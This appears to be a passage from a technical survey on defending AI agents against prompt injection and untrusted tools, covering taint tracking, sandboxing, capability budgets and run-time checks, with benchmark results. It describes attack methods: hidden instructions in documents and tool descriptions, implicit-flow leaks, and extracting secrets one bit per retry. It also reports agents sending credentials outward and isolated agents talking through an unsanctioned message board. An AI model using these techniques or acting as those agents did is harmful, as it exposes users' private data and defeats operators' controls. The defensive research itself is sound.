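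Proving that a program does everything it should takes much more work. The proof of the seL4 kernel took about eleven person-years for 8,700 lines of C, not counting general tools developed along the way (Klein et al., 2009). Even a complete proof of a skill's script would not cover the skill's written instructions, whose effect depends on the model that reads them.

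## What does taint tracking still guarantee around a tool nobody can inspect?

Even when nobody can find out how the PDF converter works, the operator knows which files went into it and where they came from. Taint tracking uses this knowledge to label data by origin and keeps the labels attached as the agent uses the data. Adding rules on where labelled data may go makes this information-flow control, which can protect P2 (private file contents never reach outsiders) without anyone understanding the converter. The protection fails if the converter can choose its own labels or send data past the checks.

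### How labels combine

The computer scientist Dorothy Denning published the standard model in 1976. Her labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a join, written $\sqcup$. The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. When an agent mixes data, the result gets the join of the labels:

$$\text{trusted} \sqcup \text{untrusted} = \text{untrusted} \qquad\quad \text{public} \sqcup \text{private} = \text{private}$$

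A label usually has separate parts for trustworthiness and secrecy because the two are independent. For example, a supplier's brochure is untrusted but public, while the user's own budget is trusted but private.

Costa and colleagues also use a finer secrecy label, which lists the people who may read the data. Only people on both lists may read a mixture:

$$\{\text{supplier}, \text{user}, \text{manager}\} \sqcup \{\text{user}, \text{manager}\} = \{\text{user}, \text{manager}\}$$

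Before each tool call, the loop compares the labels with a policy. Two rules cover most cases:

- **Trusted action:** the agent may take a consequential action, such as paying a bill, only if the decision and its details depend on trusted data alone.
- **Permitted flow:** the agent may send data only to people who may read all of it.

### P2 in the example agent

Suppose the user asks the agent to compare the fee in a supplier's contract with the budget and mail the result to the user's manager. The supplier sent the contract to both the user and the manager, so all three may read it. The loop puts every tool result into the context window and enforces the permitted-flow rule.

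| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the context window afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The user makes the request | trusted, anyone may read | trusted, anyone may read |
| 2. The mail reader returns the supplier's mail | untrusted; supplier, user, manager | untrusted; supplier, user, manager |
| 3. The converter turns the PDF into text | untrusted; supplier, user, manager | untrusted; supplier, user, manager |
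| 4. The file reader returns the budget | trusted; user, manager | untrusted; user, manager |
| 5. The model writes a mail to the manager | untrusted; user, manager | untrusted; user, manager |

The loop sends the mail because the manager is allowed to read everything in the context window. In step 3, the text inherits its label from the PDF, so the loop can label the text without information about how the converter produced it.

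Suppose the contract contains a hidden instruction to send the comparison to the supplier. If the model follows it, the loop blocks the mail, because the supplier isn't a permitted reader after step 4. Before step 4, the loop would have let the agent quote the contract to the supplier, who wrote it.

If the operator applied the trusted-action rule to mail, the loop would also block the mail to the manager, which the user had asked for. This is because the context window is untrusted from step 2 onwards.

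### FIDES: hiding untrusted text from the model

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, avoids this problem by keeping untrusted text out of the main model's context window:

1. The converter returns its text. The loop stores it in a variable called `#text`, and the model sees only that name.
2. The model asks a quarantined model, a second language model without any tools, to compare `#text` with the budget. The loop stores the answer as `#comparison`.
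3. The model calls the mail sender with the manager as the recipient and `#comparison` as the body. The loop fills in the text.

The main model has read nothing untrusted, so its decision to send the mail and its choice of recipient still count as trusted. The body is untrusted, but the policy can allow that. A hidden sentence in the contract could still make the quarantined model write a false comparison, so P4 isn't protected.

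Sometimes the main model needs information from the untrusted text before it can choose the next step. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to "yes" or "no", and the policy can let the main model act on it, because an attacker can't fit an instruction into one bit. But that answer can still determine whether a payment goes out. If the converter inserts a signature into an unsigned contract, the quarantined model may correctly answer "yes" when asked whether the text has one.

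Costa and colleagues describe what their loop can enforce as a combination of safety properties and explicit secrecy. The safety part can include P1, because the loop can check past events, such as approvals, before each call. Explicit secrecy is the weaker substitute for noninterference that they chose for agents. They define it by requiring, for every run, that

$$d_1 =_{\mathbf{L}} d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_{\mathbf{L}} g(d_2)$$

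Here $d_1$ is the stored data at the start of the run and $d_2$ is any other possible version of it. The symbol $=_{\mathbf{L}}$ means two versions have the same public parts, and $g$ is the combined effect of the agent's tool calls in that run. In words, if someone replays the same calls on different secrets, outsiders see no difference.

Taken literally, this definition misses an obvious leak. Suppose the model reads a budget of \$60,000 and puts that figure in an email to an outsider. A replay repeats the same calls with the same arguments, so it sends "\$60,000" whatever the budget file contains, and the formula still holds despite the leak. FIDES would block the email because of the label on the context window, but a proof of explicit secrecy in this form wouldn't show that FIDES blocks it.

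In 2025, Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without label checks. None succeeded against any of the designs with the checks, after the researchers removed cases the benchmark had misjudged. The table shows how many tasks the agents completed when nobody attacked them.

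| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Chat (Slack) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The checks didn't lower the ordinary agent's performance on travel tasks, because the policy lets many travel tools work with untrusted data. FIDES did worse on these tasks because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With the stronger model o1, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%.

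The test couldn't show what happens when a label is wrong. Costa and colleagues labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so every attack came through a field that was correctly labelled untrusted.

### Influence without copying

Explicit secrecy does not cover implicit flows, in which a secret affects what a program does without the program copying it anywhere. For example, a program might mail "hello" to an outsider only if the contract is worth more than a million dollars. A tracker can catch this by recording that the program reached the mail command through a condition that depends on private data.

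The textbook example is harder to catch:

```
a = yes
b = yes
if the contract is worth more than $1 million: a = no
if a is yes: b = no
if b is yes: mail "hello" to an outsider
```

Suppose the tracker marks a variable as private when the program changes it under a private condition.

| Contract | Third line | Fourth line | Fifth line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over \$1 million | `a` becomes "no" and private | the program skips the change to `b` | `b` is "yes" and public, so the mail goes out |
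| \$1 million or less | the program skips the change to `a` | `a` is public, so `b` becomes "no" and stays public | no mail |

The outsider learns the answer from whether an email arrives. The tracker can't label a change that the program doesn't make, so it marks `b` as public in both runs and misses the leak.

Garby and colleagues found this flaw in CaMeL, another defence against prompt injection. In CaMeL, one model writes a program to carry out the user's request, a quarantined model reads the untrusted data, and an interpreter tracks labels while the program runs.

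A standard remedy is to stop the program whenever it tries to change something public under a private condition. In the example, the program would stop at the third line if the contract were large, so no mail would go out in either case. Stopping still reveals one bit to anyone who notices it. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL restarts failed programs from ordinary Python code, which doesn't track labels, so an attacker could collect one bit per attempt. Twenty attempts with different thresholds could find a contract's value to the dollar if it is below about a million, because $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$.

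A person can exploit an implicit flow just by talking to an agent. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who asks an agent to clean up a page of real and invented private details. The attacker learns which details are real from the entries the agent refuses to delete. In a test with live Gmail and Notion accounts, this attack extracted 34.7% of the private items when the agent's model decided what was private, and none when a checker outside the model decided.

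Cai, Wen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, argue that trackers for language models must follow influence on decisions as well as content. In one of their examples, a poisoned search result persuades an agent to send its findings to an attacker's server instead of using them in a local program. The tool call that sends them contains only the agent's own findings, so comparing its text with the search result would not reveal the influence. Their tool, NeuroTaint, replaces the suspicious source with neutral text and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call. It also keeps the labels of stored notes, so it can connect a report to a document the agent read days earlier.

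In 400 test scenarios, 200 of which contained a real flow from source to action, NeuroTaint found 187 of the flows and raised 16 false alarms. A baseline that Cai and colleagues call FIDES found 108 and raised 106 false alarms. That baseline mainly checks whether a path exists between two tools, whereas in the loop that Costa and colleagues describe, everything the model writes inherits the label of its context window. A call prompted by a poisoned search result would therefore count as untrusted even if it copied nothing from that result. NeuroTaint is more selective, which reduces false alarms but causes it to miss some flows. It examines logs after a run, so it can't prevent the leaks it explains.

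### A proof for every program in a language

LLMbda, a language Garby and colleagues designed for writing agents, prevents implicit flows as well as direct copying. It gives the conversation with the model its own label. If the model reads an untrusted contract and then writes code, the code runs with the untrusted label, and everything it computes carries that label too. A program can also have a model read the contract in a separate conversation, so that the main conversation doesn't take on the untrusted label. Programmers can therefore write their own quarantined model in LLMbda, whereas FIDES has one built in.

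Their noninterference theorem allows for models that choose words at random and programs that may never finish. Take two runs that differ only in their secrets, and let $\mu(o)$ and $\nu(o)$ be the probabilities that the program finishes and an outsider sees result $o$. The theorem guarantees that

$$\sum_{o} \max\big(\mu(o), \nu(o)\big) \;\le\; 1$$

For example, suppose an agent opens a mail with "Hi" or "Hello":

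| | Hi | Hello | Never finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small contract | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Large contract | 40% | 45% | 15% |

The larger values for "Hi" and "Hello" add up to 95%, so the condition holds. The outsider can still learn a little about the contract, but only because the program sometimes hangs. If both programs always finish, the condition holds only if the two sets of probabilities are equal.

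Garby and colleagues then tested an agent written in LLMbda on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They ran each combination of 16 tasks and 9 attacks three times with each of three models, and two attacks succeeded in the 1,296 runs.

These two failures are consistent with the theorem because the agent used an exception, LLMbda's `endorse` command, which relabels untrusted data as trusted. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent's program endorsed those contents before anyone had seen them, so the payment passed the check. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing data can't weaken the protection of secrets, but wherever a program endorses data, it removes the protection against untrusted data. When they removed the command, the same attack failed.

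Two failures in 1,296 runs also isn't a general failure rate, because in 873 of those runs the attack needed a tool that the agent's program would never have called. The design would have stopped those attacks without any labels. For an agent that spent all day paying bills from files, a typical attack would need only a tool the program already calls, which is the more dangerous case.

Removing the command means the agent completes fewer tasks, because some tasks require it to act on untrusted data. The number completed fell from 36 of 48 to 30 with one model, and from 31 to 26 with another. CaMeL completed 18 of 48 with its policy checks on.

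### What a dishonest tool can do

The guarantees so far assume that the tools behave as described. FIDES treats the model, the system messages and the tool descriptions as trusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which builds on FIDES, also treats the tools' code as trusted. In LLMbda, the tools are functions written in the language itself, and their author has to label data sources correctly. None of these assumptions covers an unverified converter.

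The way FIDES labels a tool's result shows where a dishonest converter could interfere:

$$\ell_{\text{result}} = \ell_{\text{call}} \;\sqcup\; \bigsqcup_{a \in \text{args}} \ell_a \;\sqcup\; \bigsqcup_{x \in R(f)} \ell_x$$

The label combines those of the decision to call tool $f$, the arguments, and all the stored data in $R(f)$, the set of items that the tool may read. The converter could break the guarantee in several ways:

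- It could read a file that isn't in $R(f)$. If it hid the budget figure in the contract text, the text would still have the contract's label, and the loop would let the agent send it to the supplier.
- It could choose a false label. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) presents an experimental release of FIDES in which each tool's own code attaches labels to its results. A dishonest converter could label its text as trusted.
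- It could put an instruction in its description. FIDES treats descriptions as trusted, so the model could obey the instruction without the label of the context window changing.
- It could send the contract to an outsider through its own network connection, where the loop checks no labels.

Labels can also be wrong even when nobody is dishonest. Microsoft warns that its release treats an unlabelled tool's output as trusted and public, and the company is considering a stricter default. If an unlabelled converter opened the contract itself and was the first tool the agent called, the agent could send the contract to anyone.

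An operator can fix the labelling by assigning labels in trusted code around the tool, as Costa and colleagues did in their tests. This code should mark everything from an unverified converter as untrusted, even if the PDF came from a trusted source, because the converter's author can also influence the text. But this code can't stop the converter from reading other files or using the network, so the operator also has to control what the converter can access.

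### Labelling at the boundary

LLMbda can track data inside a program only if the program is written in its language. The alternative is to treat the tool as a closed box and give its output the labels of all its inputs. This is less precise, but it works for any code and covers implicit flows inside the box. The output gets the budget's label whether the converter copied the budget figure or only used it to choose between "3 May" and "May 3".

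The operating system HiStar, which Nickolai Zeldovich and colleagues presented in 2006, used this idea to confine a virus scanner. A scanner has to read all of a user's private files and needs regular updates from the internet, so a malicious one could easily steal data. In HiStar, a process that has read private files can't send anything to the network, and a separate process downloads the updates. Only a small trusted program may pass the scanner's findings to the user. The user's files stay private even if an attacker wrote the scanner, but HiStar doesn't guarantee that the scanner finds viruses. Confining a converter in the same way would protect P2 but not P4.

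Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, apply boundary labelling to the command line, where agents run programs whose effects are hard to predict. FLOWSH runs each command in a sandbox, an isolated environment that exposes only what the operator allows. One monitor records every file that the command opens, and all network traffic goes through a proxy. The output gets the label

$$\ell_{\text{output}} = \ell_{\text{agent}} \;\sqcup\; \bigsqcup_{f \in F} \ell(f) \;\sqcup\; \bigsqcup_{e \in E} \ell(e)$$

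where $\ell_{\text{agent}}$ is the label of the agent's context window, $F$ is the set of files that the command opened, and $E$ is the set of servers it contacted. FIDES relies on a list of what a tool may read, but FLOWSH observes what it does read. A converter that secretly opened the budget file would therefore produce text that the agent couldn't send to the supplier. Program files count as inputs too, so an untrusted converter makes its own output untrusted.

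FLOWSH keeps a command's file changes in a separate layer until the command ends, then applies them if the policy allows. It checks network requests before they leave, because nobody can take back data that a server has received. Even a request to read a web page counts as sending data, since the page's address could contain a secret. FLOWSH also stores labels with the files, so the labels still apply in later sessions.

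Using the model GPT-6.2 Sol, Kim and colleagues compared FLOWSH with several alternatives on 17 office and research tasks and on 89 programming and system tasks from Terminal-Bench. Each system had to ask for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe.

| System | Office tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
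|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox that allows everything | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Sandbox with typical limits | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 |
| Labels on the agent only | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
| FLOWSH | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

When only the agent had labels, the system had to assume the worst about every command and ask for approval each time. FLOWSH, which observes each command, completed the same share of Terminal-Bench tasks with far fewer requests (last two rows).

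They also ran attacks with nobody available to approve anything. As soon as the model read an attacker's text, the attacker controlled everything the model wrote. None of 40 attacks succeeded against FLOWSH, while all 51 succeeded in the sandbox that allowed everything. The result doesn't depend on the model's ability to recognise an attack. But all the attacks began with text in an email, web page or similar source, and none with a malicious program the user had already installed.

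In these tests, FLOWSH trusted package registries. Its policy lets a command contact a server if the server is allowed to receive all the data the command has read, or if all of that data is trusted. Suppose a user installs a malicious package from a trusted registry, and its code reads a private file that is also labelled as trusted. Every input is then trusted, so the policy lets the code send the file anywhere without approval. The malicious versions of LiteLLM came from PyPI, which an operator might well have labelled as trusted. Kim and colleagues mention that an operator can remove the exception for trusted data, though this leads to more approval requests. Labelling packages as untrusted until someone has checked them would also close this gap.

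FLOWSH also trusts the model, the tool descriptions, and all software that runs outside the sandbox on the same computer. If the converter runs on its vendor's server, the proxy can check whether the contract may be sent to that vendor, but it can't control what the vendor does with it.

### The cost of cautious labels

Labels become more restrictive every time the agent reads something, and only an explicit exception can loosen them. Microsoft notes that one untrusted item makes the rest of a run untrusted unless the developer removes that item. FLOWSH also adds unnecessary restrictions. If a command writes a harmless file and then reads a private one, the harmless file gets the private label too, because FLOWSH checks file changes only after the command finishes.

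Most of the blocked tasks combine untrusted and private data. Without anyone to approve exceptions, FLOWSH completed all 24 runs of office tasks that didn't need both kinds of data, but only 6 of the 27 runs of tasks that did. The user's request to compare a supplier's contract with a private budget needs both.

People therefore have to approve exceptions, so the guarantee depends on their judgment. The FLOWSH tests used an ideal approver, which rejected every action that an attack had influenced and approved all others. Real users are less careful. Kim and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and say that nobody has yet tested whether the information from FLOWSH helps people decide correctly.

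Agents can reduce the number of human decisions they need by taking the policy into account when they plan. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, a version of FIDES in which the model knows the labels and rules and must justify reading untrusted text before it does so. On AgentDojo, this cut the number of human decisions by a factor of up to 1.9.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. This also increases the risk, because if a converter had altered the account number in a list of ten payments, a user who endorsed the text would have approved all ten with one click.

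## How far do isolation and limited permissions bound the damage?

The labels around the PDF converter are reliable only if the converter can't open other files or use the network on its own. An operator can arrange this by limiting its permissions, which also limits the harm it can do directly, even if nobody ever reads its code. The underlying principle is least privilege, which means that a program should have only the permissions it needs for its job. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the classic statement of this principle.

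### Calculating the worst case

How much a program needs depends on how it receives its work. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, compare two Unix commands that copy a file:

```
cp contract.pdf copy.pdf
cat < contract.pdf > copy.pdf
```

The program `cp` receives two file names and has to open the files itself, so at minimum it needs permission to open any file the user can. When `cat` copies a file, the command shell opens both files first and passes them to it, so `cat` needs no other access. Unix still runs `cat` with the user's full privileges, though, so the operator has to remove the ones it doesn't need.

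In an object-capability system, programs never have the general permission in the first place. A capability is a reference that both identifies an object, such as a file, and permits its use. A program can act only through capabilities it started with, capabilities to objects it created, and capabilities it received from a program it was already connected to. This makes it possible to calculate the converter's worst case:

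1. List the capabilities that the converter starts with and those the loop will hand it.
2. For each object on the list, add everything that object could reach or pass on.
3. Repeat until nothing new appears.

If an unverified converter can access only one open PDF and one place to write text, it can damage only those two things, as long as nothing acts on the text.

Step 2 can be too pessimistic. If the converter held a capability to the mail gateway, the calculation would count the whole internet among the things the converter could affect, because the gateway can reach it. Someone who knows that the gateway sends only approved mail can use a tighter bound. Miller and Shapiro build several small trusted programs for this purpose. One forwards requests to an object until its owner turns the forwarding off. With it, the user could end the converter's access after each job.

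*Reasoning about Object Capabilities with Logical Relations and Effect Parametricity*, by Devriese, Birkedal and Piessens, proves a limit on the effects code can have in a simplified version of JavaScript. Once someone has defined which effects are acceptable, code will have only acceptable effects if everything it can use has only acceptable effects, no matter who wrote the code. For example, code that can print only through a function restricted to capital letters will never print a lowercase letter.

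The definition of "acceptable" must allow any two acceptable effects to be performed one after the other, so a limit of one mail per task requires a stored counter that the mail function checks. The definition also can't restrict what the code returns, because no choice of capabilities can force code to return a particular value. The theorem can therefore help with P1 but not with P4, which requires the converted text to be faithful to the PDF.

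### The converter under three set-ups

Suppose the mail agent sends all its outside mail through the gateway, and the loop has a timer. The table shows what an operator can still guarantee if the converter is malicious.

| Property | Full access to the user's account | One PDF in, text out, no network | One PDF in, text out, with network |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1: no outside mail without approval | no | yes | no |
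| P2: private files never reach outsiders | no | only against the converter's code, not its text | no: it can send out every PDF it receives |
| P3: every request gets an answer | no | only an answer or a failure report within the time limit | only an answer or a failure report within the time limit |
| P4: faithful text | no | no | no |

With full access to the account, the converter can send mail, copy any file, forge entries in the approval log, and stop the loop and its timer.

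In the second set-up, the robust proof of P1 applies. The argument for the weaker form of P3 also applies if the operator limits the converter's memory and processor time. Each file still needs a fresh copy of the converter, because a reused copy could store part of a private contract and later hide it in the text of a public brochure.

Adding a network connection removes P1, because the converter can contact a mail server directly. But far less private data can leak than if the converter had access to the user's full account. If the user has 50,000 files and converts 40 of them, a malicious converter's code can send out only those 40.

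Isolation must restrict both file and network access. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, a compromised agent with access to all files could easily escape the sandbox and gain network access, while one with network access could send out files such as login keys. Even with its own network access blocked, the converter might add a command to a settings file that a program with network access later runs.

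Miller and Shapiro explain the difference between P2 and P4 with a pocket calculator from a manufacturer the buyer doesn't trust. The buyer can see that no wires come out of it, so it can't send their financial information to anyone, but its sums may still be wrong. The buyer loses that assurance if the manufacturer offers the calculator on a website instead, because they can't tell what it is connected to. A converter that runs on its vendor's server has the same problem, and the user has no way to put it into the second set-up.

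### What a verified kernel proves

The second column of the table assumes that the operating system enforces the limits. The seL4 kernel has machine-checked proofs that it does so in the configurations that support them. In these configurations, a program can't change data without authorisation, interfere with other programs' access to resources, or learn information from them without explicit permission. On some platforms the proof extends to the binary code, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

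The theorems apply only if the system meets certain setup conditions. Isolated programs must not have write access to each other. Secrecy holds only between security domains, which the kernel schedules separately, so an operator who put the converter and a networked program in the same domain would have no proof that they can't exchange secrets. To reduce such mistakes, the project provides a language for describing who may access what, and a program that sets up the system to match the description. On supported configurations, this setup step also has a proof.

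The secrecy proof also excludes timing, so the converter could in principle signal to another program by varying how long it works. NICTA (2013), an Australian research organisation, presented the original version for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C. That version applied only if devices could not write directly to memory or interrupt the processor.

seL4 reports no functional defects in the verified code since 2009. In the same period, its developers found small defects in every class of code or hardware that the proofs only assume to be correct, including the start-up code. The assumptions are evidently where an operator should look for trouble.

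Most agents run in sandboxes on ordinary operating systems, without a proof that the isolation holds. METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had been communicating through an unsanctioned message board, so someone has to verify isolation rather than assume it.

### Isolated code, unrestricted words

Even a perfectly isolated converter can affect the rest of the system through the text it returns. Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission from authority. If Bob can't open a password file but Alice can, and she sends him copies, Bob has the authority to read the file but not the permission. Similarly, the converter has no permission to send mail, but if the model follows instructions in the text the converter returns, the converter has the authority to do whatever the model's tools allow.

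The worst-case calculation must therefore include the text, the model and every tool the model can call, because a tighter bound can be established for the gateway but not for a language model.

The MCPTox benchmark gives an idea of how often attacks in the descriptions of MCP tools take control of an agent. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran it on three models without any defence. The most effective group of attacks succeeded in 32.5% of cases against Qwen-3.8-27B, 56.5% against DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 86.9% against GPT-5.6-luna.

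*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) recommends treating tool descriptions and outputs as constrained interfaces so they can't become hidden control channels. This is easy for a tool that returns a page count but harder for a converter, which has to return free text.

Permissions must restrict an agent even when the instruction comes from its legitimate user. InfoQ (2026) describes a test at Anthropic in which a phishing attack led an employee to ask Claude Code to fetch cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Blocking access to either the credentials or the address would have prevented this, but a defence that only separated the user's instructions from other text would not have, because the request came from the user.

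### Permissions that travel with the data

Qu and colleagues also assessed how far sandboxing and similar methods achieve Tool Integrity, their requirement that the system keep components to their documented behaviour. The system must prevent a component from reading unrelated files, contacting undeclared servers, changing stored data outside its scope, or running extra commands. The five defences they examined for the agent OpenClaw do this only partially.

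Sandboxing gives only partial coverage because it can't stop unwanted actions within the permissions it grants. The problem is small for the converter, which needs very few permissions. It is much larger for a tool like postmark-mcp, because sending a hidden copy of an email requires the same permission as sending the email itself. Qu and colleagues argue their case without experiments.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, limit where data may go after a tool returns it. Their program, ChainCaps, sits between the agent and its MCP servers and gives every value a budget, meaning the set of destinations it may still reach. When a tool $t$ combines values $x_1, \dots, x_k$ into a result $y$, the result gets

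$$B(y) = \text{Pass}(t) \cap B(x_1) \cap \dots \cap B(x_k)$$

where $\text{Pass}(t)$ is the largest budget that the tool's results may have. The reader lists in FIDES work by the same intersection, so a comparison of the supplier's contract with the user's private figures could again go to the manager but not to the supplier.

An intersection never adds a destination, so if ChainCaps allows a call to a destination without a special exception, every source that contributed to the call permitted that destination at the start. This is the paper's main theorem. ChainCaps also keeps a budget for the context window, much as FIDES keeps a label for it.

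A budget is a more convenient notation than ordinary labels here, but it distinguishes the same number of cases. Jiang and colleagues argue that labels are awkward because $m$ kinds of destination require $2^m$ of them, while a budget needs only $m$ yes-or-no entries, but a list of $m$ such entries also has $2^m$ possible values. ChainCaps adds the ability to cover actions as well as readers, such as writing to one folder or sending data to one web address.

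In tests with five models on 56 attacks and 26 harmless tasks, ChainCaps reduced the success rate of attacks from between 25% and 68% to below 5%, and the agents still completed at least 96% of the harmless tasks. However, ChainCaps wrongly blocked 45% of a set of harder harmless scenarios, or 20% if it reset the budget of the context window between tasks.

These results depend on the manifests, the files that describe what each tool reads, where it can send data, and its value of $\text{Pass}$. In a separate test, manifests written by experts blocked every attack without blocking any legitimate work. Naive manifests blocked only 27.3% of attacks and let the agent complete half of the harmless tasks.

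ChainCaps expressly excludes malicious tool servers. A converter with its own network connection could send the contract out undetected, and one that supplied its own manifest could claim an unlimited budget. The method is much more useful for an unverified converter when the converter runs in a sandbox and the operator writes the manifest. The sandbox restricts the converter to acting through the text it returns, and the budget limits where anything based on that text can go. Using both still wouldn't protect P4, and the agent's choice of actions could still reveal a secret.

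### Permissions that come from the request

PACE, a system that Li and colleagues built, checks each tool call immediately before it runs and decides whether to allow it. They argue that a review before installation often can't replace this check. Suppose a mail skill's code always sends whatever text the model supplies. In one version, the written instructions prescribe a fixed template, and in another they tell the model to copy a password into the mail. A reviewer who sees only the code and the interface can't distinguish the two versions, so if the reviewer must never remove a needed safeguard, both must keep the run-time check. The argument doesn't apply to a review that can tell the versions apart.

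PACE makes two checks:

- **Paths:** it records where data came from and looks for a route from private data or untrusted text to a harmful action. If it finds one, it proposes to cut the route, usually by blocking the call.
- **Effects:** it compares what the call would do with permissions derived from the user's own request. If the user asked for a mail to the manager, a mail to the supplier isn't covered.

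Most of an agent's useful calls come after the model has read something, so the path check flags most of them. In tests on part of the AgentDyn benchmark, it proposed a cut in 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls, or 88%. With the path check as its only defence, the agent completed none of those tasks, compared with 66.7% with no defence.

The version of PACE that Li and colleagues evaluated therefore restores a blocked call if the effect check approves it. This makes the agent usable, but there is no longer a proof that the recorded routes are cut. Li and colleagues didn't test a stricter version that keeps the proof, but the results for the path check suggest that it would complete few tasks.

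The table compares the costs of ChainCaps and PACE. For the full benchmarks, PACE's attack figures are for the most successful group of attacks.

| Defence and test | Attacks that succeed, without and with it | Tasks completed, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| ChainCaps, five models | 25.2–67.8%, then 0–4.8% | 100%, then 96–100% |
| PACE, AgentDojo, three models | 48.0–100%, then 0–8.1% | 62.6–75.7%, then 59.7–75.3% |
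| PACE, all of AgentDyn, Qwen | 32.5%, then 0% | 63.4%, then 60.5% |
| PACE, part of AgentDyn, Qwen | 25.0%, then 0% | 66.7%, then 33.3% |

The last two rows use the same model, but the loss of useful work is about 3 percentage points in one and 33 in the other. The smaller test had a different mix of tasks, so an operator can't assume that the average loss applies to their own tasks. PACE was also weaker against some attacks than the table suggests. On a version of the InjecAgent benchmark, 30.8% of attacks still succeeded against GPT-5.6-luna.

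PACE can't detect what a tool does internally, so it too needs a sandbox around the converter. But it covers a case that sandboxing misses, in which the converter's text leads the model to make a call the user never asked for.

### Dividing abilities among several agents

*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia et al., 2026) proposes applying least privilege to the models themselves. Many kinds of harm, such as those enabled by the "lethal trifecta", require several abilities at once. If no single agent has all of them, agents can cause the harm only by interacting through an interface, where the operator can inspect or block what passes between them.

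Three agents could share the mail agent's work. The first could read the converter's text but have no access to private files or mail. The second could work with the private files but have no contact with outsiders. The third could send mail but would receive only content that a checker had approved. An instruction hidden in the converter's text would then reach an agent with very little power to carry it out.

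Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal has drawbacks. A divided system has less general ability for the same computing power, and coordination can use up whatever specialisation saves. Some work, such as open-ended research, may be hard to divide at all. They also warn about the orchestrator, the agent that distributes the work. If it can read everything and call every other agent, then one agent again has all the dangerous abilities. They don't report experiments, so nobody can yet compare these drawbacks numerically with those of ChainCaps and PACE.

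A more fundamental objection is that separated abilities can recombine, as Spera's theorem on unsafe unions shows (*Safety is Non-Compositional*, 2026). *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a related result for agents that exchange messages. It constructs pairs of agents in which neither requests a forbidden tool on any input when working alone, but one does when the two can send each other numbers.

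Hyland and colleagues concede that the safety boundary is a property of the whole graph of interactions, and that dividing a system into modules is only a rule of thumb without theorems about composition.

Despite this objection, the gateway's proof of P1 covers any combination of agents, as long as they have no other connection to the outside, such as shared files or a common web service.

P2 is harder, because a message that the checker approves may still contain something secret. The operator can limit the leak by restricting what the agent with the private files can send. If that agent can only choose one of eight prepared replies, its choice reveals at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, however the agents cooperate. Eight replies might be enough for confirming a meeting, but comparing a contract with a budget requires free text, and a few hundred words can hide a password.

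## Can the rest of the system check or outvote a bad component?

A converter can return "\$5,000" for a fee of \$50,000 even if it is isolated and its text is labeled. To protect P4 (faithful text), trusted code has to check the converter's answer or compare it with answers from other components.

### Answers that come with evidence

Suppose an operator asks an untrusted program to write 8,051 as a product of two whole numbers greater than 1, and the program returns 83 and 97. Finding the factors of a large number can take an enormous amount of work, but checking them takes one multiplication:

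$$83 \times 97 = 8{,}051$$

The operator can accept this answer without knowing anything about the program or its author.

A certifying algorithm is a program that returns evidence, called a witness, with each answer. A small trusted program, the checker, then accepts or rejects the answer. For an input $x$, an answer $y$, a witness $w$ and a checker $C$, the operator needs

$$\forall x, y, w:\;\; C(x, y, w) = \text{accept} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Correct}(x, y)$$

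The guarantee covers anything the untrusted program could return, so only the checker has to be in the trusted computing base. In the factorisation example, the checker can verify the answer without a separate witness.

A "no" answer often needs different evidence from a "yes". Suppose a manager wants to divide the staff into two teams so that no two people who have quarrelled are on the same team. A certifying algorithm returns the teams if this is possible, and otherwise returns a loop of quarrels among an odd number of people, for example Anna with Ben, Ben with Carla, and Carla with Anna. Any division into two teams puts two of these three people together.

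Mehlhorn's *Certifying Algorithms* points out that a supplier can keep the program secret and publish only the checker, so the method works for components that nobody can inspect. Rizkallah's *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification* adds that checkers are simple enough to verify formally, while verifying a complex algorithm in reasonable time is hard.

A checker guarantees only that accepted answers are correct. The program may never return one, so P3 can still fail. The program can also leak a secret through the order of the factors, unless the checker sorts them.

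### Code that comes with a proof

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, applied the same idea to software that an operating system receives from an untrusted source. Their method is called proof-carrying code:

1. The operating system's developers publish a safety policy.
2. The supplier delivers a program with a formal proof that the program obeys the policy.
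3. The operating system checks the proof against the program it has received, and runs the program only if the proof is valid.

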